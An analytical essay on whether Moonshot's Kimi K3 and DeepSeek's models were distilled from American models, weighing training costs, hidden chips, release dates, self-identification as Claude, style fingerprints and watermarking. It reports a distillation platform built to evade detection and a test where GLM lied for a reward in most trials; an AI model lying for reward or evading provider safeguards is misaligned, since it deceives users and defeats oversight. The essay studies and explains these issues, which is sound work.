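If a follower matched this leader a year later for $6 million, it would have spent a third of the expected cost at the slowest rate of cost decline, but twice the expected cost at the fastest.

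The formula can estimate how long after the leading model a developer could be expected to train V3 for $5.6 million. If V3 had fully matched a model that cost $30 million, the gap would be 39 months if costs fell by a factor of 1.68 a year, 15 months at a factor of 4 and 9 months at a factor of 10. Amodei's allowance for V3's lower quality shortens the 15 months to just under 9, which agrees with his estimate that V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older. But this result depends on his allowance and on the $30 million, which is only a guess at what "a few $10M's" means. With the same allowance and a factor of 4, the gap would be 5 months if the leading model cost $20 million and 13 months if it cost $50 million.

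So Amodei's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. It is also weak evidence on whether DeepSeek built its model independently, because the cost trend already reflects borrowing among developers. They read one another's papers, and some train on one another's outputs, so a follower could match the trend by copying. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

### Four explanations of a low cost

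If a follower's cost still looks too low after allowing for the trend, there are at least four possible explanations, and several can be true at once. The developer may be more efficient than its rivals, or it may have reported only part of its costs, used undisclosed chips, or borrowed capability from another model.

There is good evidence of real efficiency at DeepSeek. The company published its methods, and Amodei credited it with "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, similarly told the World Economic Forum that a shortage of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

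However, a developer's efficiency can also come partly from outside help. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) cites Nvidia records as showing that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency. Nvidia was a chip supplier, not a rival lab, so this wouldn't be the kind of hidden help in dispute, but it would mean that DeepSeek didn't achieve all of the efficiency alone. The letter also quotes the figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours from Nvidia's internal reporting, but the wording is almost identical to DeepSeek's, so Nvidia was probably repeating the figure rather than confirming it.

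Comparing the cost of one developer's final training run with another's whole research budget creates a misleading gap. The fair comparison for V3's $5.6 million is the few tens of millions of dollars that Sonnet cost, not the billions that Anthropic has raised.

Undisclosed chips and borrowed capability are harder to tell apart, because either could make up for an apparent shortage of computing power. Judging between them requires knowing how much a developer with few chips can achieve by other means.

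### How developers with less computing power keep up

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. The article considers three ways to make up for such a gap: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

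Richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing new methods, because experiments take a lot of computing power and these companies can also hire more of the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, invented reasoning models.

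Replication is a better explanation for a low training cost. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months. The team's system scored about 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it may have used half the computation. Several developers also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch estimates that training one of the followers, DeepSeek's R1, took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is $4 \times 10^{25}$. But leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights, and followers still have to do their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

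That leaves distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, which Epoch considers the most plausible way for a follower to gain more than its rivals do. The evidence "weakly" suggests that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad capabilities several-fold. The open model Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch doubts that the savings reach tenfold, partly because a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

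A follower doesn't have to close the whole gap, however, because matching a model later takes less computation. If the computation needed falls fourfold a year, a follower six months behind needs only half of what the leader used, which reduces a tenfold disadvantage to fivefold. On Epoch's estimate, distillation could make up most or all of the remaining gap, but so could having five times as many chips as outsiders know about. This calculation is rough because the tenfold figure compares companies' total spending, not individual training runs, and doesn't cover Moonshot.

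### Hidden chips as a rival explanation

US officials have made both claims about Kimi K3. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models and wrote in the same post that the company had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. These chips belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and the United States bars their sale to Chinese firms. The Information partly confirmed the claim, citing three people who said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell ones.

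Both claims could be true, but the more of K3's strength one explains, the less is left for the other to explain. Suppose K3 performs as though it took five times the computation that Moonshot's known chips could supply. If Moonshot secretly had twice as many chips as outsiders thought, distillation or other factors would need to account for only a factor of 2.5. If it had five times as many, the chips alone would account for the whole gap. Each additional GB300 therefore weakens the argument that K3 is too good for Moonshot to have built without Fable. It would not weaken direct evidence of distillation, such as records of the queries.

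How much the argument weakens depends on how many chips Moonshot used and for how long, and Kratsios's statement includes neither figure. A few servers used for testing would barely reduce the puzzle, while a large cluster running for months might remove it.

In February 2026 a senior American official made a similar claim about DeepSeek, saying that it had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs that it had used them (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The official also expected DeepSeek to claim that it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. If the official is right about the removal, outsiders can learn nothing from the absence of such signs, and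 the claim rests entirely on intelligence that the public can't examine.

The compute formula doesn't show whether DeepSeek used Blackwell chips either. DeepSeek released V4 Pro two months later and says the model has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That makes at least $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, almost three times V3's total. At the speed of the V3 run, the 10,000 H800s that Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had could have done this pre-training in about a month. DeepSeek may well have used Blackwell chips, but it didn't need them to pre-train V4 Pro.

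Secrecy about hardware is also weak evidence of distillation, because a Chinese developer has other reasons for it. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* notes that Chinese policy blocks imports of the same chips that American rules forbid Nvidia to sell there. The law on renting them abroad is less clear. According to OODA Loop, US rules might permit Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips in Thailand. Members of Congress were still discussing whether to restrict such remote access in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Even a developer that rented its chips lawfully might not want to draw attention to an arrangement that Congress could soon end.

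## What can release dates reveal?

No developer can train on the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet, so dates can rule out some accounts of how a model was made. This is why much of the argument about Kimi K3 has been about dates. Fable 5, the Anthropic model that Moonshot supposedly distilled, came out only five weeks before K3, and customers couldn't use it for about half of that time.

### The accusation and the replies

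Michael Kratsios made the accusation on X on 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release. Besides naming Fable, he wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The platform supposedly let the company avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of accessing those models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports.

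Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew, as CyberScoop pointed out. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, wrote that Chinese theft of American models "creates serious national security risks", but she doesn't confirm the claim about K3 in the remark quoted by The Standard. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times.

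No public evidence specific to Fable and K3 seems to have followed. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Neither company, as reported, gave a figure for Fable or connected the activity to K3's training. Outsiders therefore have little besides release dates with which to test Kratsios's specific claim.

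### Fifteen days or thirty-seven

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, jokingly replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. His reply appears in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

But Fable was returning on 1 July. Anthropic had first released it on 9 June, according to DW, and suspended it on 12 June, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for every customer to be sure of complying. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Anthropic understood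 that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

Accounts of K3's release date differ by a day or so, perhaps because of time zones. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Thursday 16 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the announcement on the same date and the publication of the weights on 26 July.

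| Date in 2026 | Event | Days on which customers could query Fable |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 4, up to the evening of 12 June |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable for all customers | 0, until the end of June |
| 1 July | Fable returns | 15, up to K3's launch |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own services | 10 more, up to the release of the weights |
| 26 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | |

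Customers could therefore query Fable on 19 days before K3's launch, counting partial days. Moonshot would have had longer to train on the answers, up to 37 days from the first possible query to the launch, because it could have collected some between 9 and 12 June and kept using them while Fable was offline. In principle it could also have adjusted K3 between the launch and the publication of the weights, but that couldn't explain the results that impressed people on 16 July.

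Moonshot evidently could get answers from Fable before the launch. The footnotes to its launch post, *Kimi K3*, compare the two models on several tests, including one that Moonshot built itself. They report that Fable "hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in our evaluation" on SWE Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, which presumably means that a weaker model answered in its place. A third party ran Fable for another comparison. Because Moonshot had this access, difficulty in reaching Fable is a poor argument for its innocence. But testing a competitor's model is normal and isn't distillation, so some traffic from Moonshot to Fable could have had nothing to do with training.

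### What Moonshot could have done in that time

*Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on Moonshot's technical report, gives the order of the training stages. Moonshot pre-trained the model and extended the length of text it could handle to a million tokens in four steps. It then did supervised fine-tuning and used reinforcement learning to produce nine expert models for different combinations of field and reasoning effort. Finally, it distilled those experts into one model.

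The length of these stages has to be estimated from other models. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on no more text than it used for K2, 15.5 trillion tokens, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (104 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H800s would need 33 days for that. Moonshot may have had faster chips, but it may also have used more text. Even on these numbers, a run that started on the day Fable appeared would have left four days for everything else.

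Moonshot also had to settle K3's architecture before pre-training began, which was almost certainly before 9 June. Any improvement from K3's new attention mechanisms therefore didn't come from training on Fable's answers. This partly supports Moonshot's explanation, but the company also credited better data, some of which could have been added late.

Fable's answers could have entered near the end of pre-training, but they would have been a tiny part of the text. Hamit (2026) recalls in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that, before K3 existed, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The same number of exchanges with Fable, at 5,000 tokens each, would have given Moonshot 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of a pre-training text of 15.5 trillion tokens.

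Seventeen billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. Collecting them over 19 days would require about two exchanges a second. At the same speed per chip, 2,000 H800s could train K3 on them once in less than five hours. Writing good prompts and discarding bad answers would take longer than the training. A smaller set, like the 10,750 examples the Shanghai researchers made with OpenAI's models, would take even less time.

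The stages after fine-tuning are a bigger obstacle. If Fable's answers went into the first round of fine-tuning, Moonshot would then have had to do the reinforcement learning, merge the nine experts and test the result before 16 July. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total, and Moonshot could have trained its experts at the same time, so it could have finished these stages in time if it collected the answers in June. Answers collected in July would probably have come too late for the first round, but Moonshot could still have used them in a short final round of fine-tuning, or had Fable judge the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

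There are also signs that K3 was well advanced before Fable appeared. Moonshot writes in its launch post, without giving dates, that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on the chips, late in development. ChrisGPT, a pseudonymous commentator whom NDTV quotes, claims that K3 was already in internal evaluation by April or May. If that unverified claim is right, Fable did not contribute to the version under evaluation. But developers often keep training a model while they evaluate it, so Fable could still have influenced the version that Moonshot released.

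### How far the timing argument reaches

The sceptics have good reason to say that Fable can't have been the main source of K3's abilities. Hamit reports that some industry experts doubted Fable's role because the two launches were so close together. Shen reports that other researchers stressed the lack of evidence and K3's technical innovations.

Xia's joke assumes that Moonshot would have had to do all its research, distillation and training after Fable came out. Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of its K3 model", which could describe a few days of fine-tuning on an almost finished model. Both five weeks and 15 days are enough time for that.

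This reply to the sceptics makes the accusation easier to believe but less important. If Fable contributed only to a late round of fine-tuning, Moonshot had already built most of K3 without it. Late training can still change a model a great deal, as DeepSeek showed by turning V3 into R1. So the dates limit how Fable could have helped, but we can't calculate from them how much it contributed.

Moonshot's release schedule is another reason to doubt that Fable was decisive. The company released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K3 kept to the roughly six-month interval between the previous two. If Moonshot had depended on Fable to finish K3, the 18-day suspension might have delayed it. K3 might have come out in June without the suspension, but there is no public evidence of that.

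The release dates do not weaken the claim that Moonshot used older Claude models. Anthropic made its accusation about the 3.4 million exchanges in February 2026, five months before K3's launch. It said Moonshot had targeted Claude's abilities in coding, data analysis, reasoning, tool use and computer control. Answers collected by then could have been used in almost any stage of K3's post-training, and perhaps in its pre-training text. Kratsios's remark about a platform for distilling "U.S. models" also covers this possibility, so he could be wrong about Fable but right that Moonshot had distilled Claude.

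### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's R1 provoked similar suspicions because it followed so soon after OpenAI's o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) notes that both R1 and K3 were close to the best models in the world at release. A developer that follows this closely has had less time to catch up by itself than one that is a year behind.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 almost three months before the full version. DeepSeek also released a preview before the finished R1. The gap between the two companies' releases therefore depends on which versions one compares.

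| OpenAI's release | DeepSeek's release | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days |

DeepSeek could study o1-preview from September 2024. The 46 days between the full release of o1 and the release of R1 leave out that earlier period, which makes R1 look suspiciously fast. The 69 days between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview are more informative because they show how soon DeepSeek had a working reasoning model to offer users.

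That would have been enough time to collect answers from o1-preview and train on them. However, OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the ordinary service offered final answers but not the long worked solutions that would have been most useful. DeepSeek also already had much of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. In this method, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

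On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Groups that have similar tools and draw on the same published research often reach the same result independently at about the same time. Both companies had also seen o1, which gave their timing a common cause that didn't require either of them to train on its answers.

### Why knowing that something works saves time

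Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, and that the results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for it. This information was valuable even without technical details.

A rival's success affects which projects a developer is willing to pay for. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. If the developer puts the chance of success at one in five, the expected return is $6 million and the project isn't worth starting. If a rival's success raises that estimate to four in five, the expected return is $24 million and the developer should start at once.

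A rival's announcement can also shorten the search for the right method. If exactly one of $n$ equally plausible methods works, and a developer tries them one at a time in random order, the expected number of attempts is

$$E = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

If only one of ten methods works and the developer tries them in random order, it needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. If the rival's announcement rules out six of the methods that don't work, the average falls to 2.5. At a month per attempt, the developer saves three months without seeing any of the rival's code or training on its model's answers.

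If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, DeepSeek might have built R1 later or put less computing power into it. By the counterfactual test, R1 would then depend on OpenAI for some of its timing, even if DeepSeek never used an o1 answer. That help would have been public and lawful, but a short interval between the two releases is consistent with either it or distillation.

### Why release dates differ from training dates

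A company may release a model long after the model can do useful work, so a later release date doesn't rule out that an earlier-released model learned from it. DeepSeek released V3 a month before R1, but it had used an internal version of R1 to write some of V3's fine-tuning examples.

The same problem affects the leading model. Fable existed inside Anthropic before 9 June, and an outsider with early access could have obtained its answers before the public did. Kratsios describes a platform that switched between methods of access, which sounds more like ordinary querying, but the 37 days are a limit only on public access. Political decisions can also change the dates, as when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable.

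Dated copies of K3 would be much better evidence than its launch date. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a checkpoint from 8 June scored 66 on some test, the released K3 scored 70 and the model before it scored 40. Moonshot could have released the June version as it was, so without Fable its new model would have scored at least 66. Fable could then account for at most 4 of the 30 points gained, a causal share of about 13 per cent.

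An outsider would have to trust the date on the checkpoint. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint in advance. A hash is a short code that practically no other file would produce. It reveals nothing about the weights, but it later proves that the checkpoint existed when the developer published the hash. This proof would limit only how much Fable could have contributed, since a checkpoint from June could already have learned from older Claude models.

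### Delays after a rival cuts off access

Release dates may become more informative when a developer loses access to the rival it supposedly learned from, because a delay would give some idea of how it fares without that help. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times.

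The US government restricted Chinese developers' access to chips at almost the same time, which complicates this comparison. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from overseas data centres. The same person said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two measures should affect different releases. Blocking distillation mostly disrupts post-training, so he expects it to slow the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing power mostly disrupt the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. In November, Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, while its flagship was late. That looks more like a shortage of chips than of a rival model's answers, but the new rule was only days old, and Z.ai may have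 had other problems.

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could be another test. The company's usual interval between flagships would put its release in January 2027, but a person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that losing overseas computing power could delay it until about the middle of that year. If K4 arrives on time and performs well even though American companies have blocked distillation, Moonshot probably didn't need their models' answers to keep up its pace. If K4 is late, the chip rule will explain the delay at least as well as the block on distillation.

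## What can a model's answers reveal?

Release dates can't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from older Claude models, so outsiders have looked for traces of Claude in what K3 writes. The most obvious trace is that K3 sometimes called itself Claude in the days after its launch. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, had done the same in January 2026, which Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* calls "a signal that the model was trained on data from Anthropic".

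A model can learn to call itself by a rival's name even if nobody distilled the rival, so researchers have also compared models' writing styles and mistakes. A leading company can also hide marks in its model's answers, which a model trained on those answers would inherit.

### K3's claims to be Claude

In July 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked K3 in several ways what it was. It answered that it was Claude 7 times out of 48. He put the same questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls, and neither gave that answer in any of its 48 responses.

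Most of K3's claims came from a single phrasing of the question, so a different set of questions could have given a much higher or lower figure. UK AISI found similar sensitivity to phrasing when it studied whether models disclose their identity to users. Phrasing explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent.

Greenblatt also wrote the first words of an answer himself and let K3 continue, a technique called prefilling. K3 then produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, the label that a program uses to request a specific version of Claude. Claude models don't give these labels when they describe themselves, so K3 would be unlikely to learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. A log of programs' requests to Claude, however, would contain them many times. On this reading, Moonshot trained K3 on such logs and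 failed to remove the labels.

But every program that uses Claude has to specify a label, so the labels also appear in public code and documentation. K3 could have learned them there. If it had, it would probably also know the labels of OpenAI's models, but it reportedly produced only Claude's. That makes the logs a somewhat more likely source, although Moonshot may have used a lot of public code written for Claude.

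In an identity-swap experiment the same month, researchers gave seven models a hidden instruction assigning them an identity, such as "You are Claude", to see whether the name changed their behaviour. They also asked each model, with no hidden instructions, who it was. On 17 July, the day after its launch, K3 gave its own name in six of ten runs and Claude's in the other four. None of the other six models gave a wrong name. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 July, K3 named itself correctly every time, and it did not claim to be Claude in any of its 40 answers across four versions of the test.

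Many models sometimes identify themselves by the wrong name. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a March 2026 survey in which 38 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77 per cent of the time, and Kimi K2.5 39 per cent. *Who do LLMs self identify as* covers 190 models, with eight short questions in eight languages and five answers to each. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers.

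Hosting companies sometimes add hidden instructions that tell a model its name, which would spoil such a survey. To screen out these cases, the second survey sent each service a single word, such as "hi", and checked how many tokens the service counted. A count well above ten meant the company had added text.

A wrong name doesn't prove that a model was distilled from another company's. Claude has also misidentified itself, as Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese and as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian.

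A name that a model gives consistently is more informative than an occasional slip. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that when Kimi K2, an updated K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but used more than a dozen different ones. The Kimi models' consistency suggests that they learned the name from a lot of text connected with Claude, but it doesn't show where Moonshot got that text.

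### How web text can supply the name

The main innocent explanation is contamination from AI-written text on the web. During *Nature*'s review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that some web pages in its base model's training text contained answers generated by those models.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the pre-training text of OLMo-3, an openly documented model, mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. Before any fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. After the researchers fine-tuned it on answers written by people, the figure rose to 45.5 per cent. The fine-tuning taught the model to behave like an assistant, and ChatGPT was the assistant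 mentioned most often in its pre-training text.

The same researchers then tested whether a model takes on its teacher's name when the name is missing from the training data. They collected several teacher models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and left out any that mentioned an AI model or company. They fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. OLMo-3 claimed to be Claude in 2.8 per cent of its answers after training on human-written examples, and in 52.8 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers.

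The likely reason is that OLMo-3 had already learned from the web what Claude's writing looks like and that Claude wrote it. When it started to write like Claude, it also started to call itself Claude. To check this, the researchers had another model rewrite the Claude answers in broken "caveman" English and remove their formatting. In two of the three models they tested, nearly all the effect disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of the 66 percentage points it had gained from the original answers, so something in their content also mattered.

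These results support the accusation against Moonshot to some extent, because they show that training on Claude's answers can make a model call itself Claude. But a developer doesn't have to collect those answers from Anthropic's servers. Data sets of them circulate openly on the web, often without a clear source. A developer could also train on answers from an open-weight model that had learned from Claude.

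An obvious objection to contamination as the explanation for K3 is that other developers train on much the same web, yet Greenblatt's Qwen control never claimed to be Claude. But developers may differ in how thoroughly they correct the name during post-training. Users had noticed earlier Chinese models claiming to be ChatGPT, so developers had a reason to train against that name. In the hidden reasoning it writes before an answer, K3 mentions OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a creator it should avoid claiming. Moonshot may therefore have removed OpenAI's name more carefully than Anthropic's.

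Even if K3's name came from distillation, that would be little evidence of how much Moonshot gained. Training on a thousand answers to everyday questions was enough to change the name a model gave itself, but would hardly have made it a better programmer. A model can also adopt another's name without adopting its positions. After training on Claude's answers, the largest Qwen model in the experiment claimed to be Claude 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after training on human answers. But it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, while Claude Sonnet 4 described its status as contested.

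### Why a missing name proves so little

A developer that wanted to hide distillation could use a simple search to replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. The OLMo-3 result suggests that this wouldn't always be enough, since a model can infer the name from the style. The developer could then add training examples in which the model names itself correctly. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* found that such post-training suppresses the effect, but more in some models than in others.

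A developer that runs the model on its own servers can even more easily add a hidden instruction with the right name. K3's sudden improvement between 17 and 20 July looks like the result of such an instruction, since retraining and testing a model that size in three days would be difficult. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a vendor's table of test results, appears to show a later version, K3.1 Pro, naming itself correctly in every answer. Researchers can avoid hidden instructions by running the published weights themselves, but they can't avoid any changes that Moonshot made to the weights before publishing them.

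A model that always gives its own name may still have learned a great deal from a rival. If it gives the rival's name, that is better evidence, because it shows that text connected with the rival reached the model. But if Moonshot copied a rival through a platform built to avoid detection, as Kratsios described, one might expect it to have checked what its model called itself. People at Moonshot may have overlooked the name, different teams may have collected the data and trained the model, or there may have been no covert operation.

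### Style and behaviour

Style is harder to remove than a name, because it runs through every sentence. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* describes a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, trained on writing by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new texts 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing.

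The 2.9 per cent error rate applies to telling five known models apart. A classifier like this can only output one of those five, so it would assign K3's writing to whichever model it most resembled, even if K3 had learned from none of them. To use the classifier to detect distillation, researchers would also need to test it on models known to have trained on Claude's answers and on models known not to have. Those tests would show how often it wrongly identifies a model as trained on Claude's answers.

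The identity-swap experiment used a simpler method, a count of a few habits of style. The figures below come from answers to questions that offered the models a reward for lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often began its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you".

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | K3, told it is Claude | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, told it is Claude |
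|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honesty phrase with "with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 48% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 61% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 54% | 93% |

K3 used the phrase most typical of Claude one eighth as often as Claude did, and its punctuation was like GPT-5.2's. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style. GLM-5.2, when told the same thing, exaggerated Claude's style, using "I appreciate" in 61 per cent of its answers, compared with 1 per cent of Claude's. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of how Claude talks, possibly from the web.

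This is some evidence that K3 isn't a close copy of Claude, but it isn't strong, because the researchers chose the phrases by hand and compared K3 with only one version of Claude. Greenblatt found that K3 talks about its values much as Claude does, but that its hidden reasoning reads more like that of OpenAI's models. A developer interested in programming could also train on Claude's code and give its model its own conversational style. Claude's code contains few phrases like "I want to be direct with you", so the model wouldn't necessarily pick them up.

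Behaviour can be even more misleading than style. GLM lied for a reward in 63 to 69 per cent of the tests when it had no instructions, but in only 22 per cent when told that it was Claude. Other identities, including its own name or just "helpful assistant", also lowered the rate, to between 20 and 40 per cent, so the name Claude had no clear effect of its own. Without that comparison, GLM would seem to have inherited Claude's honesty.

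K3 lied in at most 1 per cent of the tests, whatever name it had. In that respect it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 equally. On personality questionnaires, K3's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet's on seven of eight traits, but GLM's answers matched Sonnet's almost as well. Developers all want an honest and helpful assistant, so their models can end up with similar personalities without learning from one another.

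### Shared mistakes

Teachers catch copying in exams by comparing wrong answers, since two good students will both get most questions right. The same reasoning could apply to models. Suppose two models both fail 20 questions, each of which has five equally tempting wrong answers. If the models made their mistakes independently, we would expect them to give the same wrong answer to four of the 20. If they gave the same wrong answer to 15, they would probably have something in common.

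K3 and Claude might make the same mistakes because both were trained on the same false statements from the web. Developers also buy similar training data, which could have the same effect. So an investigator should compare the number of mistakes K3 shares with Claude to the number that other models of similar ability share with Claude.

One auditing method checks a model's identity by asking it for obscure numbers at the edge of its knowledge, where its answers are stable but other models tend to give different ones. In a test on 16 commercial services, the method flagged all 155 cases in which a cheaper model had replaced the advertised one and raised no false alarms.

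The method shows whether two services run the same model, which is much easier than showing that one model learned from another. Another test compares the single-token answers that models give to a fixed set of prompts. When it was used to confirm that a service was running a particular model, it could be set so that false alarms and missed cases were both 7.3 per cent. When it was used to assign a model to its family, it was right only 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. A model trained on some of a rival's answers would normally be less closely related to the rival's model than members of the same family are to each other, so the error rate for detecting distillation could be higher still.

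The number-recall audit also found that 7 of the 27 combinations of platform and model it checked, across six platforms that resell access, didn't match the real model. The mismatches were mostly where the platform claimed to offer expensive Claude models. This complicates tracing Claude's answers, because a Chinese developer that bought "Claude" answers through such a reseller might have trained on another model's answers without knowing it.

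### Marks that a student inherits

Checking whether particular Claude answers were in K3's training data would be a more direct test. But Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, note that most methods for detecting individual texts in a large model's pre-training data do little better than chance. They propose that a model's owner mark its answers in advance, so that any student model trained on them develops a detectable pattern in its output.

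Their method builds on an older scheme, the red-and-green-list watermark. Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", a random selection of a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. The teacher then makes all green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. A student that trains on the text learns a weaker version of the same preference.

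Boosting every green token equally has a cost, because it also promotes words that fit badly, and the answers get worse. Xu and colleagues concentrate the boost on tokens that are likely to influence a student. They don't know which model the student will be, so they use another model, the proxy, in its place. For each possible next token $t$, the proxy gives a probability $q_t$. Adding up these probabilities for all the tokens on the green list $S$ gives the total $L$. The method then calculates

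$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

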